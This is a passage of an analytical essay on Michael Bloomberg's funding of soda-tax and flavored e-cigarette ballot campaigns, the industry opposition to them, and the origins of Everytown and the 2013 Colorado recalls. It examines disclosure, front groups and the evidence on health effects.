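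San Francisco's two soda tax votes give some idea of how much Bloomberg's money mattered. He stayed out of the 2014 campaign, in which the industry outspent supporters by at least 35 to 1, and 55 percent of voters still backed the tax. It failed because the measure reserved the revenue for health and nutrition programs, and California required a two-thirds majority for taxes with a specific purpose. In 2016 supporters directed the revenue to the city's general budget, so they needed only a simple majority, which the 2014 measure had also won. Support rose seven points, but supporters had also halved the proposed rate, from two cents an ounce to one, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from Bloomberg's $9.3 million.

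### Shopkeepers, groceries and the outside billionaire

The beverage industry often campaigned under names that suggested groups of residents. AlterNet (2016) reported that it backed the Coalition for an Affordable City in San Francisco in 2014. In Berkeley it used Californians for Food & Beverage Choice. *Big Soda Is Outspending Its Opposition 10-to-1 to Fight a Soda Tax*, an opinion article in The Nation, called that group an astroturf organization. Miller (2017) reported in *Rate Bloomberg's new pop tax TV ad* that the industry's Can the Tax Coalition in Cook County held an event with retailers and a local chamber of commerce.

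Many of these allies had real objections, as did the shopkeepers whom tobacco companies recruited in the 1990s. A store near a city boundary can lose customers to one across it, and a soda tax takes a larger share of a poor family's income than of a rich family's. But the industry also paid for some of the campaigning. Opponents of Cook County's tax paid people $11 an hour to circulate petitions, according to a *Chicago Tribune* report quoted in MediaPost's *Big soda wins big as Chicago kills soda tax*.

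Santa Cruz Local, a news site, reported in 2026 that Hector Marin, a young activist and former city council candidate, had agreed to sue the city of Santa Cruz, California, in his own name over the wording of its 2024 soda tax measure. Nobody told him who was paying, but he understood it was probably the beverage industry. After the suit failed, a campaign consultant paid him $5,000 to advise the opposition. Marin denied on the radio in February 2026 that he had taken money to oppose the tax, then told Santa Cruz Local that he had.

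Marin said he sincerely opposed the tax and that the payment let him spend more time opposing it. He also thought the industry had recruited him for his standing in the community and was "backpacking on these people of color". His sincerity does not excuse the concealment, because readers of his posts could not take the payment into account.

The other main tactic was to call soda taxes grocery taxes. In 2016 the beverage association spent at least $9.5 million on a campaign called "Don't Tax Our Groceries", according to WFAE's *Souring On Sweet?* (2016). Bay Area cities taxed the distributors that supplied sugary drinks, and distributors could pass the cost on to stores. Opponents justified the label by warning that stores might then charge slightly more for everything they sold. But when researchers surveyed more than 30 stores in Berkeley, the vast majority had raised the price of sugary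 drinks, according to BuzzFeed News' *Soda Taxes Pass In Four Cities, Dealing Blow To Big Soda*. Lauren Kane, a spokeswoman for the association, also argued that one tax would lead to others. "Once the government reaches into the grocery cart, everything else is vulnerable," she told Fox News in *Soda tax battle brewing at 2016 ballot box*.

Bloomberg's wealth also gave opponents an argument. After Cook County's repeal, the Washington Free Beacon's *Bloomberg Fails Again With Soda Tax Repeal in Cook County* described another failure for the billionaire's "crusade against soda". Health groups attacked outsiders too. When the Bay Area taxes passed in 2016, Nancy Brown, chief executive of the American Heart Association, praised voters for rejecting "the big spending and false arguments of outsiders". Bloomberg, a New Yorker, had just spent more than $18 million in two of those cities, so her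 objection to outsiders applied to him as well as to Coca-Cola. Brown would have had a better argument if she had said the soda companies were protecting their sales.

### California's deal and Washington's initiative

After losing in several cities, the industry sought state laws to preempt local soda taxes, as Philip Morris had earlier done with local smoking rules. *California may block new local soda taxes* (Cooper, 2018) reports that Arizona and Michigan already barred such taxes when California's legislature took up the issue in June 2018.

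The industry had put more than $7 million into a California ballot initiative that would have required a two-thirds vote for any local tax, including taxes that paid for basic services. On June 28, the deadline for withdrawing the initiative, the legislature banned new local taxes on groceries, defined to include soda, until 2031, and the backers withdrew it. California cities' four existing soda taxes stayed in force. CBS News quoted Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, as saying, "This industry is aiming a nuclear weapon at government in California." Governor Jerry Brown signed the ban after mayors urged him to accept the deal. In his signing statement, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California bans local soda taxes* (2018), he acknowledged that soda taxes combat the effects of too much sugar on children.

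The industry only had to threaten these legislators with something they feared more than losing soda taxes. It did not have to convince them that the taxes were bad policy or that Bloomberg was a bad person.

Seattle began taxing sweetened drinks in January 2018. Later that year, Washington State voters considered Initiative 1634, which proposed to bar local governments from adopting new taxes on groceries or raising existing ones. The campaign for it, Yes! To Affordable Groceries, spent $21.45 million, while its main opponents spent about $126,000, according to Ballotpedia's *Washington Initiative 1634, Prohibit Local Taxes on Groceries Measure (2018)*. Four soda companies and a food industry association gave almost 99 percent of the campaign's money, including $9.7 million from Coca-Cola.

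One television advertisement showed a mother in Spokane shopping for bananas and eggs. KREM, a Spokane television station, reported that the campaign acknowledged it knew of no city in Washington officially discussing a tax on basic groceries. Other cities had considered soda taxes, so the initiative addressed a real possibility, though not the grocery tax suggested by the advertisement.

Support among the campaign's listed endorsers was also weaker than the list suggested. The Spokesman-Review's *Lopsided I-1634 campaign, with millions from soda industry, blankets airwaves* reported on calls to some of the listed businesses. One man was unsure how his name had got there and had misunderstood what the initiative would do. Others said their soda distributor had asked them to sign. But Henry Kim, who worked at a Seattle grocery, knew the initiative would leave the city's tax in place and supported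 it anyway, because he did not want shops elsewhere to suffer.

The initiative passed with 56 percent of the vote. Some voters said they were confused because a "yes" vote was a vote against new taxes. Researchers later used the initiative in an experiment on whether learning who funds a measure changes people's votes. Oregon voters rejected a similar ban the same day, 57 to 43, though its campaign also appealed to affordable groceries. Supermarket chains, rather than soda companies, were among the leading donors there.

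### How both sides answer the four questions

The main funders on both sides were usually public. Anyone who looked up Initiative 1634 could find Coca-Cola's name. Disclosure had been worse in an earlier Washington campaign against labels for genetically engineered food, in which a trade group that included Coca-Cola and PepsiCo deliberately hid the sources of its money, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office. The payment to Marin was a more serious failure of disclosure than anything in the Initiative 1634 filings. On the pro-tax side, disclosure was weakest in Philadelphia, where Bloomberg gave $1.5 million to Philadelphians for a Fair Future, which KQED calls a "dark money" organization. His gift became public, but residents had no right to know who else had given.

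The soda companies stood to lose sales, and so did the shopkeepers and unionized drivers who joined them. Bloomberg did not appear to own a business that would gain from a soda tax, but some local supporters had a modest financial interest in one. In Berkeley, organizers first proposed using the revenue to replace an expiring grant for school gardens, and an expert panel later recommended giving more than 40 percent of it to community organizations. The city made those plans in public, so residents could weigh that interest.

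Real people took part on both sides, but they had different amounts of control. Berkeley's coalition had its measure and strategy before Bloomberg gave anything. Voters who signed petitions for California's 2018 initiative had far less control. The initiative would have required a two-thirds vote for all local taxes, but its backers gave that up in exchange for a ban on grocery taxes, which met the industry's needs but did nothing for any signers who cared about the broader rule.

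### Why Berkeley kept its tax and Cook County did not

Berkeley's campaigners went door to door in Latino neighborhoods where people worried about both prices and diabetes, and three-quarters of the city's voters approved the tax. Cook County residents never voted on their county's tax. The county board passed it in November 2016, when its president, Toni Preckwinkle, broke a tie. The tax took effect on August 2, 2017, and on October 11 the board voted to repeal it, effective December 1.

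Differences in local support may not explain why Berkeley's tax survived and Cook County's did not, because the taxes themselves were also very different. Berkeley taxed distributors of drinks with added sugar. Cook County taxed retail sales and included artificially sweetened drinks, so a gallon of zero-calorie iced tea cost an extra $1.28, which is hard to defend as a measure against sugar.

Shoppers also noticed the price more. The county tax added about 68 cents to a two-liter bottle of soda, and Chicago already charged a 3 percent soft drink tax and a 10.25 percent sales tax. Chronicle Media reported in *As soda tax goes flat, Preckwinkle looks to chart a new course* that the three taxes added about $1 to a bottle with a base price of $2.49. Some people could avoid the county tax by driving to a store outside the county.

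Residents had reason to doubt that the tax was mainly about health. Preckwinkle was counting on about $200 million a year from it. Larry Suffredin, one of the two commissioners who voted to keep it, defended his vote by saying that "first" it had balanced the 2017 budget. A resident who distrusted the county's finances could oppose the tax without caring who had paid for the advertisements.

Bloomberg's advertisements helped turn some residents further against the tax, according to a *Chicago Tribune* report cited in Consumerist's *Chicago-Area Soda Tax Fails After Only A Few Months* (2017). People already angry at the checkout may have resented a billionaire from New York telling them that the tax was good for them. But the report does not show how these already hostile residents would have reacted to the same message from a local doctor.

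Philadelphia's council also passed a tax without a public vote, included diet drinks and relied on Bloomberg's money. Its rate of 1.5 cents an ounce was higher than Cook County's, yet the city kept the tax, so none of those features alone can explain Cook County's repeal. The county's narrow first vote, the extra charge at the register and the visible budget motive probably mattered more, especially since every commissioner faced an election the next year.

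### Purchases, health and the debate on the merits

Soda taxes reduce purchases of the taxed drinks. One study found that their sales volume in Philadelphia fell by 51 percent. *Associations between Governmental Policies to Improve the Nutritional Quality of Supermarket Purchases*, a research review, cites a 38 percent fall after allowing for people who shopped outside the city. The difference shows that Philadelphia's shops lost sales to stores outside the city, but that purchases still fell overall. In Berkeley's supermarkets, sales of sugary drinks fell by 9.6 percent in a year, while they rose by 6.9 percent in comparison cities.

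The effect on people's diets is less certain. *Effectiveness of implemented global dietary interventions*, a 2024 review, describes two studies in Berkeley. One found no significant change in what residents reported drinking. In the other, three years after the tax began, residents reported having sugary drinks about one fewer time every two days. *Impact of soda tax on beverage price, sale, purchase, and consumption*, a 2023 review, reports that adults in Philadelphia drank regular soda about ten fewer times a month, but that the estimated fall in their added sugar from sweetened drinks was not statistically significant.

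The evidence on disease is even more indirect. *Evaluation of the sugar-sweetened beverage tax in Oakland, United States, 2015–2019* found a lasting drop in purchases, but it estimated large health benefits from that drop rather than observing fewer cases of diabetes. In Cook County, prices and sales returned to their earlier levels after the repeal. Powell and Leider (2020), in *Evaluation of Changes in Beverage Prices and Volume Sold*, infer that the tax had not changed how people thought about sugary drinks.

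Opponents had serious arguments about fairness, lost business and uncertain health benefits, and they often made the first two. Attacks on Bloomberg did not displace these arguments. Calling the soda tax a "grocery tax" did more to displace them, because it moved the debate to taxes on bananas and eggs.

### The contests from 2024 to 2026

Preemption has pushed some campaigners toward statewide taxes. In 2026 Connecticut legislators considered a tax of two cents an ounce to pay for free school meals. A Coca-Cola bottler testified that it would raise the price of a $1.99 bottle by 68 percent, and restaurants warned that their customers would pay more, according to Connecticut Public's *CT sugary drink tax could fund free school meals for kids* (2026). In the Philippines, the government wants to raise its tax on sugary drinks from 6 to 20 pesos per liter, and the beverage industry has warned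 of lost sales at 1.3 million neighborhood stores, according to the Daily Tribune's *Higher sugar tax threatens beverage output* (2026).

Santa Cruz challenged California's ban with a soda tax measure in 2024. The industry spent $2.8 million against it and supporters spent less than $100,000, according to Fortune, but the tax passed with 52 percent of the vote. The beverage association sued, and on June 29, 2026, a state judge ruled that the city's right to tax overrode the ban. Santa Cruz Local expected an appeal and reported that the city was holding the revenue, projected at more than $4 million over the next fiscal year, until the case ends. If the city wins, other California cities with similar charters could adopt soda taxes before the ban expires in 2031.

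Berkeley voters doubled their soda tax to two cents an ounce in November 2026, Connecticut Public's *Residents of Berkeley, California, vote to double their soda tax* (2026) reported. The city could act without waiting for the Santa Cruz case because its original tax predated the ban. Volunteers collected more than 5,000 signatures to put the increase on the ballot, according to the Ecology Center's *We Did It Once, Let's Do It Again* (2026). The American Heart Association was the main donor this time, giving more than $304,000. Less than three weeks before the results came in, KALW's *Berkeley Ballot Measure AA* (2026) found no group publicly opposing the measure.

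## The campaign against flavored e-cigarettes

E-cigarettes heat a liquid, usually containing nicotine and flavorings, into a vapor that users inhale. In September 2019 Bloomberg Philanthropies committed $160 million over three years to stopping American teenagers from vaping, mainly through bans on flavored e-cigarettes. Companies that stood to lose sales fought the bans, as soda makers had fought soda taxes. But some critics had spent decades fighting cigarette companies and feared the campaign would keep people smoking.

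### The program and its grantees

Bloomberg Philanthropies announced that it wanted cities and states to ban the sale of flavored e-cigarettes, companies to stop marketing that appealed to children, and websites to stop selling e-cigarettes until they could keep minors from buying them. It also wanted the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review products promptly, because the agency had let companies sell them for years without the review that federal law required. The target was flavor bans in at least 20 cities and states, according to *Bloomberg Takes on Vaping After Giving $1 Billion to Fight Tobacco* (Wang, 2019).

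The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which also helps run Bloomberg's tobacco grants abroad, led the program. The CDC Foundation, a charity that supports the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, agreed to track e-cigarette sales and teenage use.

The announcement disclosed Bloomberg's role, but the money was harder to trace after that. Marc Gunther, a journalist who covers philanthropy, traced some of it in *Bloomberg’s millions funded an effective campaign against vaping* (2021). He reports that Tobacco-Free Kids gave about $300,000 to Health Resources in Action, a Boston charity. The charity made grants to organizations serving Black, Latino and LGBT people, which pressed for a ban on all flavored tobacco. A legislator who heard from one of these organizations would have had to trace its funding through two other charities to learn whether any of it came from Bloomberg. In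 June 2020 Massachusetts became the first state to end the sale of all flavored tobacco products.

The American Cancer Society and the national heart and lung associations also receive Bloomberg grants, directly or through Tobacco-Free Kids. The cancer society used to tell smokers that switching completely to e-cigarettes was better than continuing to smoke. It now says nobody should use e-cigarettes to quit. One of its vice presidents attributed the change to the growth of vaping and the FDA's failure to regulate it.

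The Truth Initiative, an antismoking charity that spends about $100 million a year, also turned against vaping. It has its own endowment from the tobacco settlement and did not need Bloomberg's money to survive. Its shift is some evidence against the suspicion that the grants changed the society's position. The charity's chief executive said it was following the science on youth vaping, but several of its former leaders read that science differently.

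### Votes in San Francisco, California and Denver

San Francisco voters approved a ban on flavored tobacco in June 2018, although R.J. Reynolds spent nearly $12 million against it, according to KQED's *Juul Stops Funding Measure to Overturn San Francisco's Anti-Vaping Law*. A year later the city's Board of Supervisors voted to ban the sale of any e-cigarette that the FDA had not reviewed, which then meant all of them. Juul Labs, the San Francisco company that dominated the market, responded with Proposition C, which would have replaced the sales ban with stricter age checks and limits on how much a customer could buy.

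Juul was the only donor to the Coalition for Reasonable Vaping Regulation, the group behind San Francisco's Proposition C. Ballotpedia's *San Francisco, California, Proposition C, Authorize and Regulate Sale of Electronic Cigarettes* puts the group's contributions at $15.65 million through October 31, 2019, while KQED gives a total of more than $18 million. The opposing committee, San Francisco Kids vs. Big Tobacco, raised $7.3 million, and Bloomberg gave $6.6 million of it, or 91 percent.

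The coalition described its members as small business leaders, unions, Democratic clubs and thousands of adults who had switched from smoking. At one Democratic club, the speaker for the measure was a paid Juul consultant, according to campaign filings cited by 48 Hills, a local news site. On September 30 Juul's new chief executive withdrew the company's support, and the coalition immediately announced it would wind down. Its grocers and former smokers may well have been sincere, but they could not keep the campaign going without Juul.

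The opposing committee called itself a coalition of doctors, parents and community groups, sponsored by nonprofit health organizations. That description left out the man who supplied most of its money, though campaign filings named him. There was some basis for calling its opponent "Big Tobacco", because Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris USA, had bought 35 percent of Juul for $12.8 billion in 2018.

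Almost 82 percent of voters rejected Proposition C, though not necessarily because they supported the ban on e-cigarettes. The *San Francisco Chronicle*'s editorial board thought it absurd to outlaw e-cigarettes while every corner store sold Camels, but it also called Proposition C "by far the worst idea on this ballot". One objection was that the measure might undo the flavor ban voters had approved the year before, which Juul denied. Since Juul had also stopped campaigning five weeks before the election, the result is a poor measure of how persuasive Bloomberg's money was.

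In November 2022 California voters approved Proposition 31, which upheld a state law banning the sale of most flavored tobacco. Tobacco companies had forced the referendum, and Bloomberg was the largest donor to the campaign to keep the law.

The opposition in Denver was more local. In December 2024 the city council voted 11 to 1 to ban flavored tobacco and nicotine products, including menthol cigarettes. Five vape shop owners then turned in 17,000 signatures to force a referendum, according to the Denver Gazette's *$1B 'Vibrant Denver Bond' approved by voters* (2025). Bloomberg gave more than $5 million to Denver Kids vs Big Tobacco, which defended the ban. Filter's *Denver Voters Uphold Flavor Ban, in Blow to Tobacco Harm Reduction* called this the largest gift an individual had ever made to a Denver election campaign and reported that the ban's supporters raised $5.8 million in total.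 Opponents raised about $725,000.

About 70 percent of Denver voters kept the ban. Phil Guerin, who has run a vape and smoke shop in the city for more than 30 years, said in Westword's *After Costly Election Loss, Denver Vape Shops Face Cloudy Future* the contest felt like "me versus Michael Bloomberg". He also objected to the other side's comparisons with Big Tobacco because his father had died from smoking.

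Guerin had a point about the comparison, since Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Denver Voters Uphold Law Ending Flavored Tobacco Sales* (2025) presented the result as a win for children over the tobacco industry without distinguishing cigarette companies from independent shops. But Filter reported that companies in the nicotine industry had also given to the repeal campaign. And Guerin was president of the Rocky Mountain Smoke Free Alliance, which a voter could easily mistake for an antismoking group because of its name. His members might answer that vapor isn't smoke, but a name that mentioned vape shop owners would have been clearer.

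Supporters of restrictions won in San Francisco, where Juul outspent them two to one, and in Denver, where they outspent the shops eight to one. Bloomberg's money may have increased their margins, but winning in both cities suggests that many voters already favored the restrictions.

### What adult smokers could lose

Nicotine is addictive, but most experts blame the thousands of other chemicals in cigarette smoke for the diseases that kill smokers. People who cannot give up nicotine can reduce their risk by getting it from a less dangerous product, such as e-cigarettes. Adult vapers like flavors too, so a ban on flavored e-cigarettes makes vaping less attractive to them while tobacco-flavored cigarettes stay on sale. If enough adults keep smoking or start again as a result, the ban could cause more deaths than it prevents, even if it reduces teenage vaping.

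The argument depends on how much safer e-cigarettes are and whether they help people quit. *A thematic analysis of tobacco industry responses to the Scottish Government’s consultation* summarizes evidence on both. Public Health England, a British government agency, concluded in 2015 that e-cigarettes were about 95 percent less harmful than cigarettes. A later British government report cautioned that they still carried risks and that nobody knew their long-term effects. The 2022 edition of a review by Cochrane, an organization that pools the results of medical trials, found high-certainty evidence that e-cigarettes helped more people quit than nicotine patches and similar products did. Researchers in the trials gave e-cigarettes to people who had agreed to try to quit, so the results do not show how many smokers switch when they buy them in a shop.

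Kenneth Warner, a former dean of public health at the University of Michigan and a founding board member of the Truth Initiative, and his colleague David Mendez added vaping to a computer model of American smoking and smoking-related deaths to estimate its overall effect. They found that vaping would save more lives than it took under all but the most pessimistic assumptions, though the model cannot be used to determine which assumptions are right.

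Warner is also a past president of the Society for Research on Nicotine and Tobacco, the field's leading scientific society. In 2021 he and 14 other past presidents published an article arguing that policy focused too much on the dangers to young people. In a passage Gunther quotes in *Vaping can benefit public health*, they warned that millions of middle-aged and older smokers could soon fall seriously ill or die. They asked for equal attention to the benefits for adults and the risks to youth.

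Some critics also saw a class bias, because much of the alarm about vaping came from prosperous, well-connected parents, while the people who still smoke are more likely to be poor, homeless or mentally ill. Steven Schroeder, who led the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation during its $700 million tobacco-control campaign, complained that smokers had "fallen off the radar". He called San Francisco's policy of banning e-cigarettes while allowing Marlboros and marijuana "dubious public health".

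"Prohibition" describes that policy well, because it removed every e-cigarette from the city's stores. The word is less accurate for a law that bans flavors but lets adults buy tobacco-flavored e-cigarettes. Whether such a law amounts to prohibition in practice depends on how many smokers would accept tobacco flavor.

### Flavors, marketing and youth use

The campaign's supporters gave more weight to teenagers partly because prevention is easier than treatment. John Pierce, a public health professor at the University of California, San Diego, pointed out that it is very hard to get people to quit. Myers, then president of Tobacco-Free Kids, said that the harm to children far outweighed any documented benefit to adults. He also had reason to distrust the industry, because Juul had advertised to young people with images of fun, freedom and sex appeal.

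In its 2019 announcement, Bloomberg Philanthropies said that 97 percent of young e-cigarette users chose flavored products and that 70 percent gave flavors as a reason for vaping. Monica Federico, a Denver pediatrician, said in Denverite's *‘Denver Kids vs. Big Tobacco’ campaign wants to protect the city’s ban* (2025) that flavors hide the harshness of tobacco, making it easier to start. The 97 percent figure is weak evidence by itself, since adults like flavors too. Teenagers' own reasons for vaping are more relevant, though Filter cites research in which flavors did not rank especially high.

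Supporters of the bans also fear that vaping leads to smoking. The Scottish analysis cites strong evidence that young nonsmokers who vape are about three times as likely to start smoking as those who don't. But teenagers who will try one risky thing are more likely to try another, and a separate review was inconclusive on whether vaping was the cause. Warner noted that smoking among high school seniors fell by 16.6 percent in 2013–14, its largest one-year drop in more than 40 years, while e-cigarette use was rising fastest. That makes a large gateway effect unlikely, but smoking might have fallen further without vaping.

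Youth vaping has since declined sharply. Bloomberg Philanthropies put the number of middle and high school students who vaped at 3.6 million when it announced the program, and Bloomberg later put it at more than 5.3 million by 2019. *E-Cigarette and Nicotine Pouch Use Among Youth, United States, 2025* (Jones, Cordova and Hoffmeyer, 2026) estimates that 1.44 million, or 5.2 percent, had vaped in the previous 30 days. The rate was 5.9 percent in 2024, according to *FDA Faces Critical Choice as Youth Tobacco Use Declines* (2026), by ACS CAN, the cancer society's advocacy arm. In 2025, 1.4 percent of students smoked cigarettes, according to the FDA's *National Youth Tobacco Survey*.

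These figures come from a federal school survey in which only 36 percent of the schools approached took part. Glantz (2026), in *2025 NYTS highlights problems with FDA’s permissive policy toward e-cigarettes and*, writes that the Trump administration stopped collecting the 2025 data in April of that year. A separate CDC Foundation survey from late 2025 found that nearly 1 in 12 people aged 13 to 17 had vaped in the past month, according to Gromov (2026), in *New Date Briefs from CDC Foundation*. That is close to the federal estimate of 7.1 percent for high school students, so the two surveys roughly agree. (Jones also works for the CDC Foundation, Bloomberg's partner in the 2019 program, but the federal data are public and others can repeat her analysis.)

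Myers credited Bloomberg's funding with "measurable, significant results" after youth vaping fell between 2019 and 2020. Some state and local flavor bans probably would not have passed without the money. But Congress also raised the legal age for buying tobacco to 21 in that period, and news of deaths from vaping-related lung disease may have frightened many teenagers, so the national decline does not show how much the bans accomplished.

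Many of the teenagers who still vape are heavily dependent, and in 2025 more than a quarter vaped every day. Among middle and high school students who vaped daily, the share who had tried and failed to quit rose from about 28 percent in 2020 to 53 percent in 2024, according to Truth Initiative's *New Federal Study Highlights Progress on Youth E-Cigarette Use* (2026). Supporters of flavor bans can reasonably say that 1.44 million users are still too many, especially since 89 percent of them use flavored products.

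The slogan "Kids vs. Big Tobacco" also fits today's market less well than it fit the one Juul dominated. Among young users, 64 percent had used Geek Bar, a brand from Shenzhen, China, and 16 percent had used Vuse, which belongs to R.J. Reynolds. Juul was not among the top five brands.

### What bans do to smoking

Estimating the effect of a flavor ban requires counting cigarettes as well as e-cigarettes, including any that residents buy elsewhere. After Massachusetts banned all flavored tobacco, tax receipts suggested that the state's tobacco sales fell by about 24 percent, but sales rose in all five neighboring states. Within a year of the ban, Ulrik Boesen of the Tax Foundation, a think tank, said he saw early signs that it would not reduce total consumption. Because the ban also covered menthol cigarettes, the figures cannot isolate its effect on people who had vaped.

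Minnesota taxed e-cigarettes heavily instead of banning flavors. A National Bureau of Economic Research study cited by Gunther found that the tax increased adult smoking and reduced quitting. This supports the critics' central claim that some people treat cigarettes and e-cigarettes as substitutes, but a flavor ban may affect smokers differently than a tax does.

A third option is to restrict who can use a flavored product. Neal Benowitz, a nicotine researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, took the possible harm to teenagers' brains seriously but opposed his city's sales ban. He would have kept e-cigarettes out of gas stations and grocery stores and allowed them in tobacco shops and online, with age checks. The FDA recently authorized four flavored e-cigarettes that require age verification, pairing with a smartphone and repeated biometric checks to work. In March 2026 the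 cancer society's advocacy arm urged the agency to reject any new flavored products. That position will become harder to defend if adults switch to the locked devices and few teenagers get around the locks.

### One donor's influence on the debate

In 2021 almost all the philanthropic money in the American dispute went to opponents of vaping, and most of it came from Bloomberg. Ethan Nadelmann, the founder of the Drug Policy Alliance, told Gunther that there was "essentially, no philanthropic funding to support harm reduction". The strongest form of the complaint about elite capture is that if one foundation funds the main health charities and nobody comparable funds their critics, legislators may mistake agreement among the charities for agreement among scientists.

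A group that defends vaping against the campaign can either work with very little money or accept some from companies that sell nicotine. Accepting that money gives its opponents grounds for calling it an industry group.

Bloomberg made this worse by refusing to meet his better-informed critics. In May 2021, more than 20 specialists in tobacco control, drug policy and harm reduction wrote to ask him for a private discussion of the evidence. Vaping360's *Bloomberg refuses proposed discussion of vaping* reports that he turned them down. He had no duty to meet them, but as they reminded him, he tells others to "bring data", so he should have been willing to hear theirs.

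Several of Bloomberg's own statements about vaping needed correcting. In 2019 he said it was "as bad, if not worse, than smoking", according to WABC's *Michael Bloomberg pledges $160 million to stop kids from vaping, using e-cigarettes* (2019). He also suggested on television that it could lower a child's IQ by 10 or 15 points, but Gunther found that no reputable scientist believed this. In *Statement of Michael R. Bloomberg on the FDA denying marketing applications*, he later claimed that a Juul pod delivered as much nicotine as 20 packs of cigarettes, though his foundation's 2019 announcement had said one pack. The same announcement cited more than 450 cases of lung illness, but Wang reported that day that New York officials suspected the cause was an oil sometimes added to black-market products.

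Errors like these matter because most Americans wrongly believe vaping is at least as dangerous as smoking, and smokers who believe this see no health reason to switch. Bloomberg's claims may have contributed to the confusion, as may news of the lung illnesses and warnings from public officials.

### Who pays the critics

| Critics | Funding | Financial stake in vaping |
|---|---|---|
| Juul and tobacco companies | Their own sales | Direct |
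| Denver's vape shops | Their own sales and some nicotine company donations | Direct |
| International consumer groups | Varied; one umbrella group had a grant from a foundation funded by Philip Morris | None for ordinary members, though some groups benefit from industry-linked money |
| Foundation for a Smoke-Free World | Philip Morris International | Its funder sells cigarettes and alternatives to them |
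| Warner, Schroeder and other antismoking veterans | Mostly careers in universities, government and health charities | None apparent from those careers |

Philip Morris International, which separated from Altria in 2008, backed the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World to pay for research and projects on ending smoking. The sponsorship was public, so the foundation was not a secret front like the National Smokers Alliance. But its sole funder stood to profit if governments treated heated tobacco and e-cigarettes more leniently than cigarettes. The foundation later ended its funding agreement with the company, which removed one means of influence, and in 2024 it renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking. The new name makes its history harder to recognize, so the organization should keep mentioning Philip Morris wherever it describes its finances.

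One of the foundation's grants went to INNCO, an international consumer network. Its members include CAPHRA, the vapers' alliance that attacked Bloomberg's Philippine grants. Anyone who hears from either group should know about the grant to INNCO. But Peter Dator of Vapers PH, a CAPHRA member, said his group would accept a minimum age of 21 for vaping if the Philippines raised the cigarette age to match. A company like Philip Morris would lose some young cigarette customers if the cigarette age rose, so his position is modest evidence that the group's views are its own.

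The veterans of tobacco control are harder to dismiss. David Sweanor, a Canadian lawyer who criticized the campaign against vaping, had sued cigarette companies. Cheryl Healton, who co-wrote a 2019 essay in *Science* against restricting e-cigarettes while leaving cigarettes on sale, had run the Truth Initiative. Individual researchers may still have consulting income, which journals ask them to declare so that readers can consider it alongside the study itself. The same applies on the other side. *The impacts of e‐cigarette flavours*, a publicly funded overview of reviews, discloses that one author received consultancy money from the Truth Initiative.

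Tobacco companies and their allies found the veterans useful. Tobacco Asia, an industry magazine, quoted Warner and Gunther in an article that also carried the charge of "philanthro-colonialism". The companies could agree with Warner about flavors without having paid him or influenced his work, though a campaigner who had spent years exposing front groups might understandably suspect another when scientists and cigarette companies began making the same argument. Sweanor argued that restrictions on vaping protected cigarette sales. If he was right, Bloomberg's campaign also helped cigarette makers, but that would not prove that Bloomberg worked for them.

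Campaigners who called every critic an industry front would be making the same mistake they objected to when opponents called them fronts for Bloomberg. CAPHRA also made this mistake. When Filipino youth and student organizations criticized the country's vape bill, CAPHRA's executive coordinator, Nancy Loucas, said their statement was "undoubtedly funded and driven out of America", according to *Caught! Bloomberg's Fingerprints Try To Smear Filipino Vape Bill*, a press release published by Scoop. The release identified no grant to any of the groups.

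## Background checks for gun sales on the ballot

Federal law requires licensed gun dealers, but not private sellers, to check buyers for felony convictions and other disqualifying records. Voters in Washington State in 2014, and in Nevada and Maine in 2016, decided whether to extend the checks to private sales. Everytown for Gun Safety, which Michael Bloomberg co-founded, was the largest donor to all three campaigns for the measures. Opponents attacked the measures as a New York billionaire's project and could document his money, but Everytown also had volunteers who had started organizing without him.

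### How Everytown began

In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. In response, Shannon Watts, a mother of five who had worked in public relations, started a Facebook page. She had 75 Facebook friends at the time, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How One Angry Mother Built an Army of Activists*. The page grew into Moms Demand Action for Gun Sense in America, which claimed more than 130,000 members within a year.

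Bloomberg already had a gun-control group, Mayors Against Illegal Guns, which he founded in 2006 with Thomas Menino, the mayor of Boston. It had money and more than 1,000 mayors, but few activists. Its chairman, John Feinblatt, said that Moms Demand Action would fill "the intensity gap", according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Bloomberg's Mayors Against Illegal Guns Merges with Grassroots Group*. The two groups merged and launched Everytown in 2014 with a $50 million commitment from Bloomberg.

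NRA-ILA (2018), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association (NRA), wrongly described Everytown for Gun Safety as Bloomberg's "front group". A front group conceals its sponsor, but Everytown named Bloomberg as its chair when it launched. Everytown's critics also haven't shown that he profits from background checks.

"Grassroots" does not describe Everytown well either. Bloomberg Philanthropies calls it the country's most powerful "grassroots force" and claims nearly 10 million supporters. But at its launch the group claimed 1.5 million, about what the mayors' coalition had already claimed by itself, so the figure probably includes many people who only joined a mailing list. Volunteers also have little say over a donor who can decide which state's campaign gets millions of dollars. A better description of Everytown is a real volunteer movement inside an organization that one rich man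 made far larger than its rivals.

### The Colorado recalls

Opponents of gun control had attacked Bloomberg this way before Everytown existed. In March 2013 Colorado's governor, John Hickenlooper, signed laws that extended background checks to private sales and limited the size of ammunition magazines. Gun owners then forced recall elections against two Democratic state senators, John Morse and Angela Giron. Sunlight Foundation's *Did guns beat money in Colorado recalls?* (2013) traces the effort to Victor Head, who ran a business in Pueblo with his brother. The NRA supplied about two-thirds of the recall groups' reported funding and ran advertisements claiming that Bloomberg had dictated the laws from afar.

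Bloomberg gave $350,000 to defend the senators, slightly less than the $397,153 the NRA spent against them. The senators' defenders reported far more money overall, about $3 million, and 79 percent of it came from outside Colorado. Much of the out-of-state money came from unions and national Democratic groups. Organizations on both sides also bought advertisements they did not have to report to the state.

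Both senators lost that September, and each side portrayed the other as the outsider. An NRA spokesman called Bloomberg "political poison", and Bloomberg blamed the "Washington gun lobby", according to Colorado Politics (2013).

Morse doubted that the attack had mattered. In WFDD's *Colorado Voters Recall Two Gun Control Backers*, he said he talked with more than 400 voters on their doorsteps and none mentioned Bloomberg's money, which arrived only 35 days before the election. He blamed low turnout and the lack of mail-in ballots. Having lost, he had reason to prefer that explanation, and some voters may have been too polite to raise the subject. But the NRA's only evidence about voters' reasons was the result.

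The attack did affect Hickenlooper. When gun owners tried to recall a third senator that fall, he asked national gun-control groups to stay out, saying Coloradans like to "solve their own problems". An attack on a donor can therefore deprive a campaign of money or allies even if it changes no votes.

### Three similar measures

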